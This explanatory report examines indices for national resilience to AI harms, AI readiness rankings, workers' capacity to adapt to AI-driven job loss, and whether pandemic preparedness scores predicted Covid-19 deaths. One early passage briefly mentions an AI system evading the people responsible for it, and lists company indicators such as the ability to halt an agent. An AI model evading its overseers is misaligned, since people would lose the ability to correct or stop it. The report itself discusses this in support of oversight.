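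National averages can hide a dangerous dependence on one supplier. The London hospitals in the Synnovis attack were vulnerable because they shared a laboratory, and a count of beds or doctors would not have revealed this dependence. Gandhi and colleagues give a larger example from Australia, where a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines, police and telecommunications in July 2024, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. They mention the country's reliance on foreign technology as a rough guide to its exposure, but their prototype has no indicator for it. A government adapting the framework could add one, such as the share of hospitals that would lose essential systems if a particular company failed.

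The framework has no indicators for loss of control over AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found that the definitions were not yet good enough for assessing a whole society. There is less agreement about what to count because it is much less clear what a country needs when an AI system evades the people responsible for it than what a hospital needs in an epidemic.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) made some progress in a follow-up, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, which adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They found the definitions adequate for companies, because managing agents is directly a company's job and risk specialists have already written practical recommendations for it. Their 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without human approval, whether someone can halt it, and whether the company keeps records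 of what it did.

Simons and colleagues then tried these indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents covered measures that also help sell products, such as identity controls for agents and defensive security tools, more thoroughly than emergency shutdown duties, incident disclosure or remedies for people who are harmed. Public documents are limited evidence because they may not match what a company does. The indicators could still help a hospital choose a supplier, but they don't measure whether the country could cope if that supplier failed to stop its agent.

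### Tools that governments already use

Governments have several other ways to assess themselves. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced the latest Government AI Readiness Index for Oxford Insights, a consultancy. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit (2026) includes a self-assessment questionnaire for governments. The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which is separate from Oxford Insights, designed *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026).

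| Tool | Source of the evidence | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 69 indicators for 195 countries | Readiness to adopt AI, with one pillar out of six on resilience |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Official data and surveys, as of 2023 | Readiness to adopt AI |
| OECD self-assessment | Governments' own answers to about 85 questions | Policies for adopting and governing AI |
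| Oxford cybersecurity metric | Discussions with officials, companies and academics, using 59 indicators | Ability to withstand AI-related cyber harm |

The same statistic can count towards both a country's readiness to adopt AI and its vulnerability to harm. About 97.1% of Australians use the internet. The IMF counts internet use in a country's favour because people need a connection to use AI. Gandhi and colleagues list the same figure under vulnerability because a society that depends on digital services has more to lose when they fail. Both are reasonable, but they mean that wider internet use can improve a country's readiness score while also increasing its exposure.

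#### The IMF's index

The IMF's index has four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. For most indicators, the IMF takes the country's value *x* and places it between the lowest and highest values in the sample:

score = (*x* − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If internet use ranged from 10% to 100%, for example, a country at 97.1% would score about 0.97. A score of 1 on an indicator therefore means "best in the sample", so the index has the same baseline problem that Gandhi and colleagues encountered in Australia. The IMF averages the indicators within each part and then averages the four parts.

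The IMF presented the index at its launch as a tool to help policymakers manage AI's risks as well as spread its benefits (Melina, 2024, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*). But in its notes, the IMF describes the index's focus as preparedness to adopt AI. The roughly 30 indicators include telephone lines, postal reliability and tariffs. Only a few directly concern a country's ability to withstand harm, mainly secure internet servers, retraining policies and the share of people with social protection. The IMF also advises against using the index for rankings, partly because several indicators record people's perceptions.

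Levy Yeyati (2025) reads the index differently. In *Are we ready for AI?*, he distinguishes "readiness", the capacity to adopt AI, from "preparedness", the capacity to adapt to its effects. A country with excellent networks but weak social protection could be ready but unprepared. Levy Yeyati classes the IMF's index as a measure of preparedness and an earlier version of the Oxford Insights index as a measure of readiness. But the paper also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two, far above the average of 0.47 across the five main indices it compares. A planner would therefore learn much the same thing from either index, and the list of indicators suggests that this is mostly how well a country can adopt AI.

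#### The Government AI Readiness Index

Until recently, Oxford Insights measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition of its index measures more broadly how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The resilience pillar covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of AI and prepares for new threats to national security.

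Readers can therefore use the index to assess both adoption and harm, provided that they look past the overall rank. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall, with 97.27 out of 100 for public sector adoption but only 43.15 for resilience. Kenya ranks 68th overall but 18th on the resilience pillar, with a score of 70.74. An official who compared only the overall ranks would conclude that the Emirates were better prepared in general.

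The overall ranks are also somewhat unreliable. Oxford Insights replaced the December 2025 edition a month later because it contained incorrect scores. Cruz (2025) had reported the Philippines in 49th place in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, but the country ranked 43rd in the replacement edition.

Iida and colleagues say the resilience score measures how countries engage with AI safety and security, so even this score is not quite what a hospital planner needs. They link the Pacific region's relatively good result to Australia and New Zealand, which have both set up AI safety institutes and joined an international network of them. Kenya is the network's only member in sub-Saharan Africa, which may help explain its high score. An AI safety institute can warn a government about a dangerous model, but it doesn't give hospitals in Nairobi more beds or offline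 backups. Australia scored 82.94 for resilience, among the highest in the world, a year after 85% of its government bodies had fallen short of their own cybersecurity requirements.

#### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD asks governments to assess themselves in six areas: governance, research and investment, computing power, data, adoption, and education. For each policy, they tick "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes / Implemented". Most questions are about promoting or governing AI, such as whether the country subsidises computing power, supports AI start-ups or has visas for foreign researchers.

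A handful of questions do concern harm. The OECD asks whether a country has:

- a system for reporting or responding to AI incidents;
- a way to identify AI systems that threaten national security, especially in critical infrastructure;
- safeguards for AI agents;
- cybersecurity rules that address attacks on AI systems;
- rules that keep public bodies from depending on one AI supplier;
- regular monitoring of AI's effects on jobs.

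A government could use these questions as a quick checklist, and the one about suppliers covers a gap in the Australian prototype. But a tick shows only that a policy exists. A ministry could truthfully answer "Implemented" for an incident response plan that no hospital has rehearsed. Combining "No" and "Don't know" in one box also hides whether a government has no plan or doesn't know if it has one, which are different problems.

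#### Oxford's trial in Mongolia

The Oxford cybersecurity metric is closest in purpose to the framework by Gandhi and colleagues. The GCSCC designed the metric to help countries assess their "capability to withstand AI cybersecurity risks". It consulted more than 200 experts and tried the metric in three countries before publishing the current version in March 2026. Some of the 59 indicators cover education, public trust and the use of AI for defence. Others cover the response to an attack, such as whether incident response teams have enough resources to deal with AI-related threats, and whether national crisis plans account for these threats and coordinate the main organisations involved.

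The first trial took place in Mongolia in February 2025, with funding from Britain and Japan. According to Cybil Portal's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, the researchers in the pilot phase held a one-day workshop where people from government, industry, regulators, civil society and universities discussed each question. The researchers summarised the country's strengths and weaknesses, and in Mongolia they then sent the government a report with recommendations. A second trial, described in GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness*, followed in Cyprus in March.

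Mongolia shows why adoption and resilience should be measured separately. In the 2025 readiness index, it scored 69.40 for public sector adoption and 33.84 for resilience. The index does not explain this gap. A workshop can reveal details that no international database contains, such as whether the telecoms regulator and the incident response team would know whom to call.

The evidence that the trial helped is encouraging but weak. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* reports testimonials collected over the following 12 months. Participants said that discussions had moved on from introducing AI to questions such as the risk of relying on foreign services, and that incident response teams had become more aware of automated attacks. Mongolia was also preparing a national AI strategy that seemed likely to include cybersecurity. But the GCSCC was reviewing its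 own tool, and Mongolia might have done much of this anyway. Some of the reported effects, such as a push for nationwide AI adoption, could increase the country's exposure. The review does not measure whether Mongolian organisations became better at stopping or recovering from an attack.

The workshop method is still worth copying, because it could supply the kind of detailed cyber information that Gandhi and colleagues couldn't find for Australia. A government could use their three categories to decide what to look for, use its own legal requirements as baselines, and hold workshops where statistics are missing. It would also need to cover biological risks, which the Oxford metric leaves out. Job losses would need different data. The IMF's figures on retraining and social protection describe whole countries, so a labour ministry cannot use them to find the workers who would struggle most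 after losing a job.

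## Measuring which workers could cope with losing their jobs

Marketing managers and secretaries in the United States are about equally exposed to AI, but the managers would probably recover much more easily from losing their jobs. A labour ministry that wants to help the people who would struggle most therefore has to measure more than exposure. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of adaptive capacity, meaning a worker's ability to find a new job and limit the damage from losing the old one. The index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the American workforce.

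### How exposed a job is to AI

Economists generally call a task exposed if an AI system has capabilities relevant to performing it. An occupation's exposure is roughly the share of its tasks that are exposed. Manning and Aguirre take their scores from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who went through the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and judged which ones a worker could finish in half the time with a language model of GPT-4's generation. A task counts as one if the model alone would be enough, and as half if someone would first have to build extra software around the model. Suppose a receptionist has ten tasks. If the model alone could halve the time for four of them and another four would need extra software, the score is (4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 60%.

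A high score doesn't mean that the job will disappear. An employer whose receptionists answer enquiries twice as fast might cut staff, but might also handle more enquiries or give the receptionists other work. Workers may not use AI for everything it could help with, either. According to a review published by Brookings, an American think tank, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use. The scores are also dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and probably miss tasks that newer models can speed up.

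### What goes into the index

Manning and Aguirre chose four characteristics that earlier research links to how people fare after losing a job.

| Component | How they measure it | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | The occupation's median wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | Danish households cut spending by 30% of the income they lost, and liquid savings provided half of their self-insurance |
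| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills and activities of other occupations | Ten percentage points more transferability went with 1–4% smaller earnings losses |
| Local job density | Workers per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are | Displaced Swedish workers in sparsely populated areas lost more earnings |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Americans aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44 |

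Savings help people pay their bills and search for longer, but a longer search does not reliably lead to better pay. When Austria extended unemployment benefits by nine weeks, wages in the next job rose by 0.5%, while a study of longer benefits in Germany found that wages fell. Some recent research finds that job loss harms the youngest and oldest workers the most, but the age measure in the main version of the index counts only older workers against an occupation.

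The skills measure takes the most work. Manning and Aguirre compare each pair of occupations and give them a similarity score, which is higher the more closely their skill profiles match. They then average an occupation's similarity to all the others, giving more weight to occupations that are large or growing:

transferability = sum of (jobs × (1 + growth) × similarity) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

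Suppose a secretary could move into only two other occupations. One is very similar (0.9) and has 1 million jobs, but the government expects it to shrink by 10%. The other is less similar (0.5) and has 2 million jobs, and the government expects it to grow by 10%. The weights are 0.9 million and 2.2 million, so the secretary's transferability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 2.2 × 0.5) ÷ 3.1, or about 0.62.

Manning and Aguirre combine the four components in this order:

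1. They pull in extreme values, so that one very rich occupation cannot distort the scale.
2. They express each component as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and reverse the sign for age.
3. They average the four numbers with equal weights.
4. They rank the occupations by this average. An occupation's final score is the share of American workers whose occupations rank below it.

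An occupation that scored −0.8 for savings, −0.2 for skills, −0.1 for density and −0.9 for age would average −0.5. If 18% of workers were in occupations with a lower average, the occupation's adaptive capacity would be 18%. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights because they are simple and transparent, but accept that some components may matter more than others.

### Who is exposed and badly placed

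Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, that share would be about half. Another 6.1 million of these highly exposed workers, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity.

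The most exposed workers' advantage comes mainly from their savings and location. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. This makes the result a little less reassuring, because savings help people more with getting through unemployment than with finding new work.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
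| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |

The 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations, and the first two in the table account for more than two-thirds of them. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a version of the study for policymakers, estimates that about 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

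The total depends a good deal on where the cut-off is set. Receptionists, at 30%, are just outside the bottom quarter. Raising the cut-off to include them would add 1.3 million people in four occupations, although their circumstances would be the same. A ministry should therefore avoid a rule that gives full support at 24% and none at 30%.

The highest shares of vulnerable workers are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But the differences between places are small. The share ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 urban areas, and nine in ten areas are between 3.1% and 5.2%. Large cities have the most vulnerable workers because of their size, so aid for particular towns would miss most of them.

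### How the index would change spending

Suppose Congress set aside $10 billion to help exposed workers prepare to change jobs. If it divided the money equally among the most exposed quarter of workers, each would get about $270. About $7.1 billion would go to people in occupations with above-median capacity, including web developers and marketing managers, and only $1.6 billion would go to the 6.1 million. If Congress considered capacity as well as exposure and paid only the 6.1 million, each would get about $1,640, which might cover a short training course.

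Targeting by occupation would still be unfair to some people. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent their whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both have the same high score, but the older architect may need much more help. An official can check a person's age and savings once they apply for support.

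The index is more useful before anyone has applied, when a ministry is deciding which courses to prepare or which workers to survey. Manning and colleagues suggest using it to direct new data collection, and possibly to simplify eligibility for some programmes. The four components are more useful than the total for deciding what type of aid to offer. Two occupations could both score 20%, one because its workers have no savings and the other because its workers' skills are hard to use elsewhere. Income support would do more for the first occupation and retraining more for the second.

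### What would fail if many jobs went at once

Most of the research behind the index concerns fairly local job losses, such as a factory closing while similar employers stay open. Manning and colleagues warn that the index may be much less informative if AI affects a group of related occupations at once.

A secretary who loses a job today might become a receptionist, a medical secretary or an office clerk. All these jobs have high exposure scores, so the same software could reduce hiring in each of them, and the secretary's skills would then transfer only to jobs that no longer existed. The index partly accounts for shrinking occupations, but it relies on official employment projections for 2024–2034. In the example above, if the most similar occupation shrank by 90% instead of 10%, the secretary's transferability would fall from 0.62 to 0.52.

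A general slump would not change the transferability score. If every other occupation lost half its jobs, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same proportion. The final ranking has the same limitation, because half the workforce always ranks near or above the middle, however bad the labour market gets. A ministry can therefore use the index to decide whom to help first, but not to estimate how many people will need help.

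Job density could even become a disadvantage. A large city normally offers a displaced clerk many possible employers, but if they all cut clerical staff in the same year, the clerk would also face many rivals for each remaining post. Savings would still help, but enough for a six-month search would run out if the search took two years. Occupations with little exposure to AI could suffer too. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which AI could hardly do but which might become overcrowded if displaced clerks moved into it.

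The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed workers from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find a job, which may be an early sign of this problem. In the American index, high exposure usually goes with high adaptive capacity, so one would expect many of these workers to do comparatively well. Canada's labour market is different, and the difficulty may have other causes, but the finding is a reason not to assume that workers with high adaptive capacity scores are protected.

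### What had happened to jobs by 2026

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

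Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

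Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The difference could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, or that AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

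Remote work is another possible explanation. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking economies. They found that AI's effect on early-career hiring largely disappears once they account for working from home. Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of home working, the gap they had found narrowed only from 18 to 15 points. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports from French data.

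In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer people were leaving permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

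Canadian researchers are more doubtful about AI's role. Mehdi and Frenette, of Statistics Canada, say it is unclear whether recent trends reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes, trade tensions with the United States or some combination. They add that some of their results reflect trends that began before AI was widely available, which suggests that at least part of the change has a broader cause. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

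### Why this does not give a budget for adjustment aid

In all three countries, the change has come mainly through hiring. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job separations. Most adjustment aid, such as severance pay or retraining after a layoff, goes to people who have lost a job, so a 23-year-old who never got a first job would not qualify for it.

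The index also leaves out people looking for their first job, because Manning and Aguirre designed it for people who lose the jobs they have. It gives a better score to occupations with few workers over 55. Software developers, for example, score well because of their pay, savings and skills, but a graduate looking for a first programming job may have little money and no experience. A ministry that followed the index alone would concentrate on clerks and secretaries, although the clearest employment gap so far is among people in their early twenties. Ignoring clerks and secretaries would still be risky, because a lack of layoffs by mid-2026 is weak evidence of what employers will do with better models.

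To set a budget, a ministry would need to know how many people will lose their jobs and how much help each will need. If each person who loses a job needs $10,000 of support, the cost would be about $1.2 billion if 2% of the 6.1 million workers lose their jobs in a year, and about $12 billion if 20% do. The employment studies can't narrow this range much. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

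A ministry could deal with some of this uncertainty through aid that starts automatically when an indicator moves. A ministry that watched only layoffs would have missed most of the change in youth employment since 2022, so it would also need to track hiring by age and occupation.

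## Testing whether the indicators predict anything

After a large wave of layoffs, a labour ministry could check whether workers in occupations with high adaptive capacity scores found new jobs sooner. There have been too few serious AI incidents to run a similar check on an index of national resilience to AI. Researchers could test pandemic preparedness scores because the Global Health Security Index, which supplied most of the health scores in the Australian case, came out in late 2019, just before Covid-19 began to spread around the world. The result of that test depends heavily on how researchers count the deaths.

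### How a composite index is made

A composite index is a single score made from several indicators. Its designers put the indicators on a common scale, decide how much each should count, and combine them. Their choices at each step can change a ranking, even if nothing has changed in the places being ranked.

Suppose a health ministry scores two regions from 0 to 1 on three capacities for dealing with a cyberattack on hospitals.

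| | Detecting the attack | Isolating infected systems | Restoring from backups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Region B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A ranks first by the arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by three), but B ranks first by the geometric mean (the cube root of their product). A's geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.43.

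The geometric mean suits this risk better because one gap can make the whole response fail. Region A's staff would spot the attack and contain it quickly, but its hospitals would have to keep working on paper because they couldn't restore their records. The arithmetic mean lets good detection make up for missing backups, which is reasonable only when one capacity can replace another, as with spare beds in two neighbouring hospitals. A stricter method would score each region by its weakest capacity, but then a region would get no credit for improving anything else.

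The same thing can happen with real data. Latvia ranked 17th and Belgium 19th on the 2019 Global Health Security Index, according to the scores listed in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020). Latvia scored 97.3 out of 100 for detecting epidemics but was behind Belgium in four of the other five categories. A simple average of the six categories puts Latvia ahead, by 62.3 to just under 62, but Belgium leads by 61.3 to 60.4 if the geometric mean is used instead.

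Weights can also change the ranking. On the arithmetic mean, region A leads only if backups count for less than 37.5% of the total. Designers sometimes set very precise weights. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* reports that, within the response category of the 2019 index, exercising response plans counted for 13.7% and emergency response operations for 16.8%. Equal weights are also a choice. If an index gives equal weight to three hospital indicators and one cybersecurity indicator, hospitals account for three-quarters of the total weight.

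Scaling can also change the ranking, though this is harder to notice. Suppose the ministry counts the hospital systems that each region can restore within a day and scales the counts as the IMF does, from the lowest in the sample (here 0) to the highest (here 100). Region A can restore 10 and region B can restore 60. If the best region dropped out and B became the new maximum, B's backup score would rise to 1 and A's to only 0.17. B would then overtake A on the arithmetic mean, by 0.73 to 0.66, although neither region could restore any more systems than before. This kind of scaling also gives the worst region a zero, which reduces its geometric mean to zero. Designers can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of the scale in advance.

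### The first tests against Covid-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the Global Health Security Index. They used 140 questions to score 195 countries on preventing, detecting and responding to epidemics, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public trust. The United States came first in 2019 and the United Kingdom second.

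Abbey and colleagues compared these scores with the performance of 36 OECD countries up to 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third in the index, came last. New Zealand came first, although 34 countries worldwide had scored higher in the index. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that looked better prepared tended to do worse.

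But this measure of performance was itself a composite index with serious flaws. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible, and Britain's was 0.45%. Abbey and colleagues accepted that the recovery rate was of limited use, but still gave it a quarter of the weight in the final ranking.

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores reported more deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. Age seemed to explain much of this. In a model that included the share of people aged 65 or over, each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a 10% higher death rate, and the index had no significant effect.

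Haider and colleagues also tested how quickly countries found their first case, which is closer to what the index was designed to measure. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases linked to travel from China. The timing depended mostly on their air links with China, and their index scores explained very little more. This result is more worrying for the index than the death figures, because finding cases is one of the capacities it scores. However, the regression left out countries that had missed their first case entirely, which would have been the clearest failures of detection.

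The results also depended heavily on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

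Even so, most published tests found that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship," Joseph Dieleman of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington told Devex.

### Correcting for uncounted deaths and age

A country with good laboratories and death registration finds more of its Covid-19 deaths, so it may appear to have done worse than a country that hardly tested anyone. Rich countries tend to have better-funded health systems but also older populations, and Covid-19 was much more dangerous for older people. Both effects would make well-prepared countries look bad.

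Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both from a comparison of 183 countries. Instead of reported Covid-19 deaths, they used IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They then adjusted for age with this ratio:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Covid-19 deaths expected if each age group died at the American rate

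Suppose the American rate were 0.05% for people under 65 and 1% for everyone else. Two countries each have 10 million people and 15,000 excess deaths. In the younger country, 5% of people are 65 or over, so American rates would produce 9,750 deaths, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.54. In the older country, 20% are 65 or over, so the same rates would produce 24,000 deaths, and the ratio is 0.63. The two countries have the same crude death rate, but the older one did much better after adjusting for age.

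The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, close to zero, before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, a country that scored five points higher had a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37 lower). This is a substantial difference, given that the world average was 1.79.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's creators, was part of the research team, as CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* notes. That makes independent confirmation more valuable, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Ledesma and colleagues also reported that the relationship disappeared when they replaced IHME's figures with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. Only the risk environment category still predicted lower mortality.

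They attribute the difference to the other two models' heavier reliance on reported deaths. A follow-up paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), partly supports this explanation. It estimates that countries reported only 39% of Covid-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, with about 75% reported in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. The table gives its results for the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, with income held constant.

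| Measure of Covid-19 deaths | Difference in a country with a 10% higher index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9% more | 2% fewer to 22% more |
| Estimated total deaths | 1% fewer | 11% fewer to 10% more |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 10% fewer | 19% fewer to no difference |

The result changes direction as the corrections are made, as one would expect if poor counting and age had distorted the early results. But the estimates of total deaths again come from IHME. The team found a smaller gap between excess and reported deaths in better-prepared countries when it used IHME's data, but not when it used the WHO's or *The Economist*'s. The case for the index therefore depends a good deal on whether IHME correctly estimated deaths in countries that did not count them.

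### Islands and income

In *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures* (2024), Dieleman, Murray and colleagues argued that such tests must account properly for national income. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise a study they published in December 2025 to answer criticisms of the earlier work. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and controlled for income and government corruption. They also analysed 142 non-island jurisdictions separately from 47 islands, because islands could close their borders much more easily.

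Among the non-islands, higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths. For a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher would predict 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000. Boyd and colleagues modelled the cube root of mortality, so the predicted reduction is larger where mortality is higher. It is about 57 per 100,000 for a jurisdiction with 300 excess deaths per 100,000. The model explained 48% of the variation in mortality, but that figure includes the contributions of income and corruption.

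Among the islands, index scores had no meaningful relationship with excess deaths, which averaged 59 per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere. Boyd and colleagues count the United Kingdom and Australia as islands, so the relationship they found in non-island countries does not cover either. They recommend that future versions of the index place more emphasis on border controls.

The study is also not fully independent of the earlier one, because its mortality figures come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided this problem by using registered deaths from 59 countries with complete monthly records. They estimated excess deaths by extending each country's 2015–2019 trend.

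Across all 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was no meaningful association after that. When Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened in both groups and was not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mainly reflects broader differences in national capacity. Advanced economies scored about 58 on average and emerging ones 47. Advanced economies also had lower mortality in the first two years, so a comparison across both groups would show a relationship even if preparedness had no effect on mortality.

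Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect harder to detect. In Ledesma and colleagues' follow-up, a 10% higher score was associated with between 9% and 22% fewer age-adjusted deaths in all four of the World Bank's income groups, but the uncertainty interval for each group included no effect. Preparedness probably helped somewhat on the mainland, but nobody can yet separate its effect cleanly from those of good government and wealth.

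The individual categories are more interesting to a planner than the total. The risk environment had the strongest relationship with mortality in all three studies. In the 2023 study, the correlation with mortality was −0.60 for government effectiveness alone and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The near-zero correlation could mean that emergency operations centres don't help, or equally that researchers can't tell a good one from a bad one by reading public documents.

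### Whether a gap-finding tool has to predict outcomes

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics judged the indices by the wrong test. A death total at one date is a crude measure of success because it leaves out social and economic disruption, differences within a country, and the policy changes that new variants required. More fundamentally, they say, preparedness metrics are meant to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response, and were never intended to predict outcomes. A country can have excellent laboratories and still do badly if its leaders ignore the results.

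This is a fair defence of some tools. The WHO's Joint External Evaluations are voluntary reviews meant to help a country find its "most critical gaps", as Think Global Health reports. If a review finds that a country has no laboratory able to identify a dangerous virus, its government doesn't need to see a correlation across 183 countries before it builds such a laboratory. Stoto and colleagues also point out that countries can hold one another accountable for having laboratories, but not for having good leaders or trusting citizens.

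The defence is weaker for a published ranking. The 2019 index placed every country with a score of at least 66.7 in a "most prepared" group. Most readers would take that label as a prediction that those countries would cope better than others.

Evidence can also contradict the claim that a capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". If a capacity is necessary, countries without it should do badly, even though having it doesn't guarantee a good result. Many islands had low scores and low mortality, so at least some of the capacities in the index were not necessary for an island that could close its borders. The claim fits the data for mainland countries better, though still loosely.

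A government with limited money also has to know which gaps lead to deaths, and a list of gaps does not show this. If planners never test an index against outcomes, they cannot discover that it directs money to the wrong things. Stoto and colleagues would rather study responses in detail than rely on statistical prediction, because the effect of any one capacity depends on leadership, timing and much else. Case studies can show why a plan failed, but their writers already know the outcome and can usually find a capacity that seems to explain it.

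A better approach is to test each indicator against the job it is supposed to measure. Laboratory scores should predict how quickly a country confirms cases, and backup scores should predict how quickly hospitals restore their records. Such tests need fewer assumptions than a comparison with total deaths, and planners can repeat them after small incidents. The 2024 follow-up ran a test of this kind and found that a 10% higher index score went with a 15% higher share of infections detected, although the link disappeared when the team used testing rates instead of IHME's modelled infections.

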